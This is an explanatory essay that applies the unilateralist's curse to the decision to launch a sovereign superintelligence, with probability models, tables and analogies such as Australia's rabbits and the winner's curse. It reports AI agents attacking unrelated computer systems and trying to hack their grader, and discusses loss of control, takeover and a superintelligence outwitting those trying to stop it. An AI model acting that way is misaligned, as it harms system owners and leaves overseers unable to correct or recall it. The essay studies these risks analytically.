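# The Unilateralist's Curse and the Decision to Launch a Superintelligence

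## What it means to launch a sovereign superintelligence

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any one member can start a project alone, whatever the others want. It doesn't require anyone to be selfish or reckless. People who care equally about the common good still judge a project differently, and it goes ahead as soon as the person who judges it most favourably is convinced. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, and they cite the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia as one historical case.

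Thomas Austin, a wealthy English settler, wanted rabbits to hunt on his estate near Geelong, Victoria. He reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". On Christmas Day 1859 a ship brought him 24, some wild and some domestic, from his family's land in England. Within three years they numbered in the thousands. In 1865 Austin told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his estate, which he offered as proof of how well English rabbits bred. The rabbits went on to spread at about 100 kilometres a year.

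Historians long disputed whether Australia's rabbit invasion started with one man. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared the genes of 62 rabbits from the mainland with those of British, French and domestic animals. Fifty-seven of the 62 belonged to a single group spread over thousands of kilometres, which the paper traced to the district where Austin was born. Settlers had been importing rabbits since 1788, but those were mostly domestic animals, which died out or stayed where they were. Austin's had wild ancestry, which probably explains why they spread. He had some grounds for confidence, because rabbits had done no great damage in the previous seventy years.

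The mistake harmed many other people. According to the Australian National University, the pastoralist James Cudmore reported in the early 1880s that rabbits had cut his wool clip by 80 per cent. The National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced* estimates that landowners and governments put up some 320,000 kilometres of fence. The country still had 600 million rabbits by the late 1940s. A virus released in 1950 killed them at record speed until the survivors developed resistance. At least 150 million remain, and they cost more than A$200 million a year. Austin is an imperfect example, since he wanted sport and was hardly weighing the good of the colony. But many settlers could have done what he did, and nobody has managed to undo the result of one settler's decision.

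The same question arises with superintelligence. Suppose several organisations could each release an AI far more capable than people, with a mandate to improve the world as it sees fit. Most of them think this is too dangerous, but one has studied it carefully and sincerely believes the system would do enormous good. The question is how far that organisation should trust its own estimate, given that everyone would have to live with the result of a launch.

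### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything that takes thought. Definitions differ in what they compare it with. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects human extinction if anyone builds such a system with present methods. Its paper *The Problem* (2024) defines superintelligence as an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses large organisations of people as the standard. That comparison suits this subject better, because the bodies that might try to stop a launched system are themselves large organisations.

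Equally capable systems can differ in what they are for and how often they have to ask permission. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* summarises, distinguishes several types of system.

- An **oracle** only answers questions. A pocket calculator is a narrow one that already beats any human. A general oracle might print the design of a cancer drug on request and leave people to decide whether to make it.
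- A **genie** carries out a command and then waits for the next. Told to cure cancer, it would run the laboratories itself and stop when it had finished.
- A **sovereign** acts in the world on its own, toward goals that may lie far in the future. Nobody has to tell it to cure cancer. It might do so because it has concluded that this would be good, along with a thousand other changes that nobody asked for.

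The definition of "sovereign" covers more modest systems than the word suggests. Grace points out that an AI doing an ordinary office job without supervision would count, and one reader of her guide proposed self-driving cars and automated trading systems as present-day examples. The worry below is about a *sovereign superintelligence*, an AI that is far more capable than people and has an open-ended mandate to act on its own judgment toward broad, long-range goals.

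Bostrom thought there was only a fine line between a genie and a sovereign. A thought experiment in the discussion beneath Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this. A genie that used to consult its user at every important choice now does so only occasionally, at random, and otherwise predicts the user's answer and acts on it. If it predicts well, its behaviour hardly changes. But as the consultations grow rarer, the user's part in the decisions shrinks to almost nothing, and the genie looks very much like a sovereign. The participant who proposed this saw little extra danger in it and a large practical gain, because a system that must wait for people falls behind one that doesn't. The other side thought it more likely than not that a true sovereign, which decides alone what is good in the long term, is much harder to build safely,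 and the exchange left the disagreement unresolved.

### Why a sovereign's launch is a special case

Arbital describes several advantages that the makers of a genie have because its task ends. They can limit its powers to what the task requires, it can ask them questions partway through, and they need only explain what counts as, for example, curing cancer without killing the patients. The makers of a sovereign have to convey everything that matters or give the system a reliable way to work it out. A sovereign also never reaches a point where its job is done and it comes back for review.

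Mistakes by genies can be bad enough, but some can be reversed. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations, which a gym can restore the next morning.

One reason a decent person might want to launch a sovereign is that genies leave somebody in charge of them. Whoever gives the orders is tempted every day to abuse that power, whereas the makers of a sovereign face that temptation mainly during development. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* outlines a plan, or at least a hope, based on this concern. The first people to control very capable, obedient AI would use it to enforce a worldwide halt on further development. They would then work out how to give an AI good values and launch a sovereign before someone ruthless could seize control of the obedient systems.

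A plan of this kind makes the decision for rival developers as well as for the public. A sovereign that aims to protect the world has a strong reason to prevent the launch of a dangerous competitor, and it might also prevent the launch of a better one. But if many systems of nearly equal strength already exist, a new sovereign might be unable to stop the next system. According to the essay, any attempt would probably be risky or bloody if AI improves slowly.

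*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that switching on a superintelligence with the wrong goals is irreversible, because nobody could afterwards regain control of it or change those goals. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, likewise warns that humanity will get no second chance. One commenter on the essay about alignment extends the worry to values that look right at the time, arguing that nobody foresaw that the industrial revolution would change the climate, and that a sovereign could have equally unexpected side effects that no one could correct. Another replied that its makers could try to make it willing to be shut down. If that worked, they could still recall it, so switching it on would not be a launch in the sense used here.

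Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also affects projects that people can undo, though less severely, since someone still has to notice the error and spend resources reversing it. Australia spent more than a century trying to control an introduced animal that wasn't trying to outwit anyone. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be harder to stop, because it would have every reason to outwit the people trying to stop it.

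### When a launch happens

*Launch* here means the step after which a sovereign superintelligence acts in the world and its makers can no longer reliably recall it. The easiest way to picture a launch is to imagine a finished system in a sealed laboratory. A board meets, and someone either switches the system on or doesn't.

Current practice looks more gradual. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, describes how companies are passing their own research to AI agents: first the work, then the checking of the work, and eventually the decisions. Running an AI laboratory is narrower than a mandate over the world, but the same mechanism applies. A process can go only as fast as its slowest stage, and once machines do most of the work, that stage is the people who remain. Anthropic has reported that sessions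 of its model Claude spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Each further human step removed brings a larger gain in speed than the one before, so the pressure to remove people grows as fewer of them are left.

Control can pass to a system gradually, without anyone ever asking whether to launch it. A manager might ask only whether to drop one approval, and dropping it may be sensible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as a build-up of such delegations, many of them rational where they were made, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says control is given away "one delegation at a time". As an illustration, suppose a company takes twenty steps, each with a 3 per cent chance of putting the system beyond recall. Each step looks acceptable on its own, but the chance of still being able to recall the system after all twenty is 0.97^20, or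 about 54 per cent. The company has therefore taken a 46 per cent risk of losing that ability without ever deciding whether to accept the total risk.

If a launch is a long series of delegations rather than the flip of a switch, the decision also no longer has a single owner. Engineers, managers and customers can each delegate a little more, and two companies could disagree in good faith about whether one of them had already launched.

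It does have the advantage that the early steps are reversible and people can learn from them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does not count dependence on AI, or a temporary loss of control, as permanent disempowerment as long as people have a realistic way to restore their influence. The definition of launch follows the same idea. Reliability declines gradually, so the exact threshold is partly a matter of convention, and the makers may discover that they have crossed it only when they try to recall the system and fail.

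### Where developers stand at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field, and the strongest Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, are some months behind. None has launched a sovereign superintelligence. The leaders are close together. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly in September 2026 that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company with a comfortable lead would have less reason to say this. The companies already delegate much of their work to AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and that the share of the company's AI research and development led by AI rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts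 of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday. People still set the overall direction and make the major go/no-go decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues say that the companies expect to complete the handover to AI in 2027 or 2028.

### Expected value and error

Anyone deciding whether to launch has to weigh uncertain outcomes. The standard tool is *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a launch has a 90 per cent chance of a benefit worth 10 units and a 10 per cent chance of a disaster worth −100, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Because this is negative, the launch is a bad bet even though it would probably turn out well.

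Now suppose the developer underestimates the chance of disaster, putting it at 8 per cent instead of 10. The sum becomes 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2, so the launch now looks worthwhile.

Bostrom and colleagues treat slips of this kind as *random error*. The project has a true value, V*, which is its worth to the common good compared with not doing it. Each actor sees only an estimate, V* + d, where d is an error as likely to be positive as negative. A bathroom scale that reads a little high on some mornings and a little low on others has the same kind of error. An estimate can therefore be too high even if the actor is not optimistic by temperament.

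The *standard deviation* measures how widely the errors scatter. If they follow the familiar bell curve, about 68 per cent of estimates fall within one standard deviation of the truth and about 95 per cent within two. What matters is the size of the scatter relative to the value at stake. Take a project whose true value is −1:

| Standard deviation of the error | Chance that one actor's estimate comes out positive |
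|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2% |
| 1 | about 16% |
| 2 | about 31% |

These are the odds for a single actor. How they change when several can act is the subject of the formal model.

There are reasons to expect developers' estimates to vary widely for a superintelligence. No one has launched one before, so developers can't check past estimates against results. The available tests are also weak. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A cautious developer might ask the system to describe in advance what it would do. Grace doubts that this would help much, because any description short enough for a person to follow leaves out almost everything, and a system that has not detected its own errors about human values cannot identify which of the missing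 details that person would have objected to.

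## How the most favourable estimate comes to decide

A lone developer launches a harmful system only if that developer's estimate is wrong by enough. When several developers can launch, a large error by any one of them has the same result. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper behind the 2016 article, presents a small mathematical model of this.

In one hypothetical case, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by emitting sulphate aerosols. Nineteen consider it and decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average temperature falls by almost a degree for everyone. The nations would have voted nineteen to one against the plan, but the twentieth didn't need the others' agreement to act.

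The model has N actors in this position. All of them want the project to go ahead only if it serves the common good, defined loosely to include people's wellbeing, its distribution and anything else with value in itself. The project is worth the same whoever carries it out. The actors' errors are independent, so one actor's mistake gives no clue to another's. Every actor is *naive*, meaning that they launch exactly when their own estimate is positive.

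### From one actor's error to the group's

The derivation needs one piece of notation. F(x) is the probability that an actor's error, d, is x or less.

1. An actor launches if their estimate, V* + d, is above zero, which happens when d is greater than −V*. For a project worth −1, the error has to exceed +1.
2. The actor therefore holds back with probability F(−V*). If errors follow the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, F(1) is 0.841.
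3. The chance that this actor launches by mistake is p = 1 − F(−V*), here 0.159.
4. Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N actors hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V*)^N.
5. The chance that at least one of them launches is what remains: P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

With five actors, the chance that all of them reject the project is 0.841^5, or about 0.42. There is thus a 58 per cent chance that at least one launches it, even though each, judging alone, would reject it 84 per cent of the time.

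| Actors who can launch | True value −0.5 | True value −1 | True value −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | over 99% | 97% | 37% |

(The article has the risk at −1 passing one half with four actors. The exact figure is 49.9 per cent.)

The right-hand column shows that even when developers are good at recognising a really bad idea, one of them may still launch it. Each actor there is right about 98 times in 100, but with ten actors the project is launched one time in five. Bostrom and colleagues prove that the risk climbs towards certainty as actors join, because each new actor multiplies the chance that everyone holds back by the same number below one. The exception is a project so bad that no possible error could make it look good, but that requires a limit on the size of people's errors, and the bell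 curve has none.

The table gives true values in standard deviations of the error, so even an enormous disaster can fall in the middle column if developers' estimates of a superintelligence's value vary enormously. Better tests that halved this standard deviation would move a project from −1 to −2 and cut the risk with five actors from 58 to 11 per cent.

The expected loss from a project is the probability of a launch multiplied by the harm. With five actors, this loss is greatest for projects worth roughly −1. The actors will almost certainly launch a project worth −0.1, but it does little harm, and they will almost certainly not launch one worth −3. Most of the damage comes from projects that are bad enough to matter but still hard to judge.

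### Why the errors do not cancel out

Errors are as likely to be too low as too high, but they don't balance out across the group. A single overestimate is enough to launch a bad project, whereas a good project fails to launch only if everyone underestimates it. For a project worth +1, all five actors hold back about one time in 10,000, while a lone actor would hold back 16 per cent of the time.

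Having more potential launchers is therefore an advantage when the project is good. The working paper gives the expected value as V*(1 − F(−V*)^N). For a rough comparison, suppose half of all projects are worth +1 and half −1. Someone who knew every true value would gain 0.5 per project on average. A lone naive actor gains 0.34, and so do two, because the gains from the extra good projects the second actor launches exactly offset the losses from the extra bad ones. Five actors gain 0.21, and ten only 0.09. If bad projects are more common than good ones equally far from zero, even adding a second actor lowers the average gain.

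The curse does not depend on selfishness. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction and an enormous explosion might be possible. He assumed, correctly, that others were making the same discovery, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because the Germans might be working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his disclosure did more harm than good. But the errors he recognised were misjudgments of the public interest, and both had made disclosure look better than it was.

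The curse does not depend on optimism. If developers tend to overrate their own systems, the risk rises further, but this would be true even with only one developer. General pessimism could offset the curse, but it would have to be strong. To keep the chance of launching a project worth exactly nothing at or below 50%, the members of a group of five would have to underestimate such projects by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the members of a group of ten by about 1.5. The working paper suggests that cases where pessimism usefully balances the curse may be rare.

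Being able to reverse a project makes a mistake less harmful but no less likely. If people could undo a project worth −1 with a total loss of 0.2, the expected loss with five actors would fall from 0.58 to 0.12. This assumes that the project stays undone. Bostrom and colleagues warn of a wasteful tug-of-war between actors who disagree, and the aerosol case could easily produce one, with one nation cooling the planet while another tries to warm it again.

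### When one refusal is enough

A *spoiler* is an actor who can block a project alone. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agreed to release the beloved god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world, living and dead, would weep for him. Only the giantess Þökk refused, and her refusal kept Baldr in the underworld.

If a good project, worth +1, needs the consent of five actors, and each supports it unless their error is −1 or lower, then each supports it with probability 0.841. The probability that all five support it is 0.42, so there is a 58 per cent chance that somebody blocks it. In general, the chance of a block is 1 − (1 − F(−V*))^N. When errors scatter evenly around zero, this equals 1 − F(V*)^N, which is the formula for launchers with V* in place of −V*. Requiring everyone's consent to launch would therefore replace a bias towards starting bad projects, caused by acting on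 the group's highest estimate, with a bias towards stopping good ones, caused by acting on the lowest.

Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council is a potential spoiler, because a resolution fails automatically if any of them votes against it, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975. Eleven members voted for the draft, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). It would have backed Moroccan sovereignty and closed the UN peacekeeping mission there the following April. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that a Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then failed too, because it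 didn't get the nine votes it needed. The mission's mandate ran out the next day. Either draft would have kept the mission going for at least six more months, so blocking a proposal doesn't always preserve the status quo.

The case fits the model only in part. Washington supports Morocco's claim, while Moscow has long favoured a referendum with independence as an option, and both positions may reflect national interest more than honest estimates of what would be best for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem with vetoes in general, but add that governments often defend a veto by appealing to the common good. The United States did so in 2011, when it blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks.

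*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes a family of decision rules that includes both cases. Under a *quantile rule*, a group ranks its members' estimates from lowest to highest and adopts the one at a fixed place in the ranking. Launchers adopt the highest estimate and spoilers the lowest. A majority vote on whether a project is worthwhile amounts to using the median. A group can have such a rule without choosing it or writing it down. Dietrich and List count groups of animals that settle on a direction by moving off in it, and in the same sense developers who have never met already have a rule under which the most favourable estimate determines whether a superintelligence is launched.

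They also point to results showing that the median estimate isn't always the most accurate. If people's estimates lean one way, an estimate at a suitably chosen higher or lower rank is more accurate. Letting the highest estimate decide could therefore make sense for a group of extreme pessimists, but someone would have to show that the group's members really were that pessimistic.

### The winner's curse

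Bostrom and colleagues modelled their curse on an older one from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why oil companies earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988) sets out their answer in *The Winner's Curse*. A tract of seabed contains the same oil whoever buys it, but geologists' estimates of the amount differ widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts that their own geologists have overrated.

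In *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, Thaler and Imas (2025) note that the auctions a company wins are not a random sample of those it enters. Likewise, the projects that somebody launches are not a random sample of those that people have considered.

Max Bazerman and William Samuelson demonstrated the effect with business students in Boston. They auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, in 48 sealed-bid auctions. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the typical winner lost about two dollars. The group's caution didn't protect the winners, because the estimate behind the highest bid decided each auction.

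In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, bidders did worse when they had more rivals. A rational bidder bids more cautiously as rivals join, because beating many others is stronger evidence of having overestimated. Groups of three to five bidders made 65 per cent of the profit that rational bidders would have made. In groups of six or seven, participants bid more aggressively than before and lost 88 cents per auction, when rational bidders would have gained $4.68. In an experiment that Kagel and Levin ran with Douglas Dyer, managers from construction firms, which regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students. The researchers concluded that the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own trade and could not apply them in a new setting. This is some reason to doubt that experience of releasing ordinary software would prepare anyone for launching a superintelligence.

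The evidence from real oil leases is more mixed. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found that 62 per cent of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 were dry and only 22 per cent were profitable. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used different assumptions about prices and interest and concluded that the companies had made money overall. But even on their figures, 12 of 18 major bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids.

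An oil company that overpays for a tract loses its own money, which gives it a reason to bid lower next time, but a mistaken launch harms everyone, including those who judged correctly and held back. Bidders mostly disagree about the right price for a tract that one of them will get, while potential launchers disagree about whether anyone should launch a superintelligence at all.

### Juries and the middle of the crowd

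An eighteenth-century theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet gives conditions under which a larger group is more likely to decide a yes-or-no question correctly by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the result for voters who all have the same better-than-even chance of being right and who judge independently. As such a group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), the majority becomes more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

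Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, in a sense, the obverse of this theorem. A project worth −1, with the same errors as before, illustrates the contrast.

| Actors | Chance of a launch if any one can launch | Chance of a launch if a majority must favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% |

Each new member adds another estimate of the same quality. Under majority rule, that estimate helps correct the others, but when any member can launch alone, it adds another chance of a serious error.

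The statistician Francis Galton collected a famous example in 1906, at a livestock show where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) returned to Galton's papers and corrected several slips. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, which was also the average of the 787 guesses. The median was 11 pounds too high, and a quarter of the competitors guessed 1,236 pounds or more. If the highest guess had set the price, the buyer would have paid for at least 39 pounds more beef than the ox provided.

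The article on the curse describes Condorcet's theorem in terms of a group's average estimate, but the theorem strictly concerns majority votes. Dietrich and List prove a version for the median of numerical estimates, which is closer to the case of judging a project's value. They also call the assumptions of their basic version very unrealistic. People talk to each other and rely on the same evidence, so a large group can be wrong together. Shared evidence would also weaken the curse, because when actors tend to make the same mistakes, it is less likely that at least one of them will overestimate a bad project.

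### Choosing the best-looking design

A developer can run into much the same problem without rivals. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied what happens when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value. In their simplest illustration, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount, even though each estimate is unbiased.

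The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For true values 1.0 apart, their 2007 correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the chooser finds the best option 73 per cent of the time. The disappointment nearly vanishes, at 0.07, only when the values are about 3.0 apart.

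*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, argues that picking the option with the highest estimate may still be right, and that the mistake is believing the estimate. For a developer with several designs for a superintelligence, though, the size of the estimate matters, because the developer can also launch nothing, which has a value of zero on this scale. An inflated estimate can make a bad design look better than not launching.

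The two curses can combine. Suppose a developer has three designs, each truly worth −1. The chance that at least one looks worthwhile is 1 − 0.841^3, or 40 per cent, the same as for three developers with one design each. Five developers with three designs each produce fifteen estimates, and the chance that somebody launches rises above 92 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, since a developer that misjudges one of its designs is likely to misjudge the others in the same way. But counting only the developers would understate the number of chances for error.

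### When the aims differ

Economists have a more familiar explanation for why people do things that harm others: the *externality*, an effect on other people that the person deciding leaves out of the calculation. A factory owner may know exactly how dumping waste in a river affects the town downstream and still do it, because the harm falls on the town.

The unilateralist's curse would disappear if every potential launcher knew the project's true value, whereas perfect information would not stop a factory from polluting. The curse also requires at least two potential launchers, while a single factory is enough to pollute a river.

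The usual remedy for an externality is to charge the polluter for the damage. This works because it makes the polluter consider harm to others that it had ignored. A charge would do much less to stop a well-meaning actor from launching a superintelligence, because that actor already gives full weight to the harm to everyone but has underestimated it.

According to the working paper, self-interested actors may go wrong because their interests diverge from the common good, or because they overestimate what the project would bring them. A developer that stands to profit can make both mistakes. Austin wanted rabbits to shoot and also thought they would do little harm.

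## Does a superintelligence launch meet the model's conditions?

The curse threatens a superintelligence launch only if the organisations that might carry one out resemble the actors in the model. The argument that they do has five premises:

1. Several actors are able to launch.
2. One launch settles the matter for everyone.
3. Each actor can misjudge what a launch is worth.
4. Their errors are at least partly independent.
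5. Each actor decides on its own judgment.

Conditions like these need only hold approximately, according to *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay that applies a similar checklist to campaigns on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral concern.

### How many actors could launch

At the end of 2026, few developers are candidates to launch a superintelligence. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page safety agreement (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Nvidia mainly sells chips, which leaves five American developers in addition to the leading Chinese ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI. Five to ten seems a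 fair guess. With that many developers, the chance that a project worth −1 is launched is between 58 and 82 per cent in the model.

For now, the expense limits how many organisations could launch a superintelligence. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, which few organisations could raise. But the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, according to a September 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Its examples concern the price of running a model, so the estimate is a poor guide to who could train the first superintelligence.

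The unilateralist's curse matters more once a capable model is public. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, alter it and give it new instructions. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. If open models stay some months behind the leaders, many people could have a superintelligence soon after the first developer builds one. In the paper's model, a lone actor would wrongly launch a project worth −3 about once in 740 times, but with a thousand actors, the chance that at least one does is 74 per cent. By the time so many people have a superintelligence, though, an earlier launch may have determined what later ones can achieve.

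New actors can also appear unexpectedly, so a count of the known actors can miss the one who goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues recall that until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy.

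A company isn't really a single actor either. Suppose its chief executive, its board and a government must all approve a launch, and their errors are independent. The company would then launch a project worth −1 only 0.4 per cent of the time (0.159^3), and the risk from five such companies would be 2 per cent. But if the chief executive, a disloyal team of engineers and a government that seized the system could each launch it alone, five companies would amount to fifteen actors, and the risk would be about 92 per cent. The risk therefore depends on whether each party can start a launch or only stop one, as well as on the number of parties.

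The approvals that exist today look weak. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord includes outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but is voluntary. On the day the companies signed it, according to Basu, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees don't count as an approval if executives can ignore their warnings. A chief executive and a board that read the same briefing will tend to make the same mistake, so even three real approvals would not reduce the risk to 0.4 per cent.

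### Whether one launch is enough

A sovereign superintelligence would affect everyone, including people whose governments and companies had decided against launching one. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines.

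The premise fails if other systems can contain a bad one. Amodei argues that well-directed AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that someone built carelessly. This is plausible while no system is far ahead, but partial defences can increase the expected loss from the curse. Suppose they halve the harm of a launch, changing its value from −2 to −1. Every potential launcher can see that the stakes are lower, so each is more likely to go ahead. With five naive actors, the chance of a launch rises from 11 to 58 per cent, and the expected loss rises from 0.22 to 0.58. This result depends on the actors' errors staying the same size, and stronger defences would eventually reverse it. If the value of a launch were −0.1, the expected loss would be below 0.1.

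A developer may also be unable to launch without help, for example from a company that supplies its computers. The essay on digital minds describes a more general curse, in which any two members of a group can start a project together. If a project worth −1 launches only when at least two of five actors favour it, the chance of a launch is 18 per cent. That is far below the 58 per cent when any one of the five can launch alone, but slightly above the 16 per cent for a single actor with no others involved.

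The original model also assumes that a project is worth the same whoever carries it out. That is clearly false here, because some developers are more careful than others, and this difference makes the problem worse. As the essay points out, the actors most prone to error will most often go ahead when they shouldn't, and they are also likely to do the job badly. Actors who are less concerned about risk will also go ahead more often.

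### How far estimates of the danger differ

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate of that chance was 5 per cent on some wordings and 10 per cent on another. The survey predates much of today's technology, and researchers' views may have changed since.

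Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Amodei have each put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. MIRI is far more pessimistic and expects extinction. According to Basu, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked share prospectus that also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

Amodei objects to treating the danger as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they are willing to hold it back. That is a fair objection to quoting one number for the whole field, but it doesn't make an individual launch any easier to judge. The developer has to estimate how careful it has been as well as how dangerous the technology is.

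Disagreement this large means many of these people are wrong, though we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Some of the gap may also come from different values or different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe, but the model covers only errors of fact.

### The curse in terms of risk

Developers usually discuss a probability of catastrophe rather than a value of −1. The model also works with probabilities, but their errors need a suitable scale. An error of five percentage points is small if the true risk is 50 per cent but large if it is 1 per cent. Statisticians therefore often use *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An error of 1 on this scale multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

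Suppose the true risk of catastrophe from a launch is 30 per cent, and everyone agrees that a launch is acceptable only if the risk is below 10 per cent. Suppose also that errors in estimating the risk are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, so about two thirds of estimates fall between 14 and 54 per cent.

1. A true risk of 30 per cent means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.429. Its logarithm is −0.85.
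2. The limit of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Its logarithm is −2.20.
3. An actor wrongly launches if their estimate is too low by more than the difference, 1.35.
4. The bell curve gives this a probability of about 9 per cent.
5. The chance that at least one of five independent actors makes such an error is 1 − 0.91^5, or about 37 per cent. For ten actors it is 60 per cent.

If ten organisations are each right 91 times in 100, a launch that all of them would reject if they knew the facts is more likely than not, even though that accuracy would be impressive on a question this hard.

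| True risk of catastrophe | One actor launches | At least one of five | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 69% | 90% |
| 30% | 9% | 37% | 60% |
| 50% | 1% | 7% | 13% |

A standard deviation of 1 may be too low. One version of the question in the 2023 survey had a median answer of 5 per cent, yet about 38 per cent of researchers answered 10 per cent or more. If the answers were normally distributed in log-odds, their standard deviation would be well above 2. Developers with inside information should agree more closely than the researchers did, and some of the survey's spread is not error. But a standard deviation of 2 would raise the chance that at least one of five actors launches from 37 to 76 per cent.

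### An outside check on one developer

Anthropic publishes assessments of the danger from its own models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned AI actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". A report in February 2026 also called the risk from automated research very low. Three months later, METR (2026) replied that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion.

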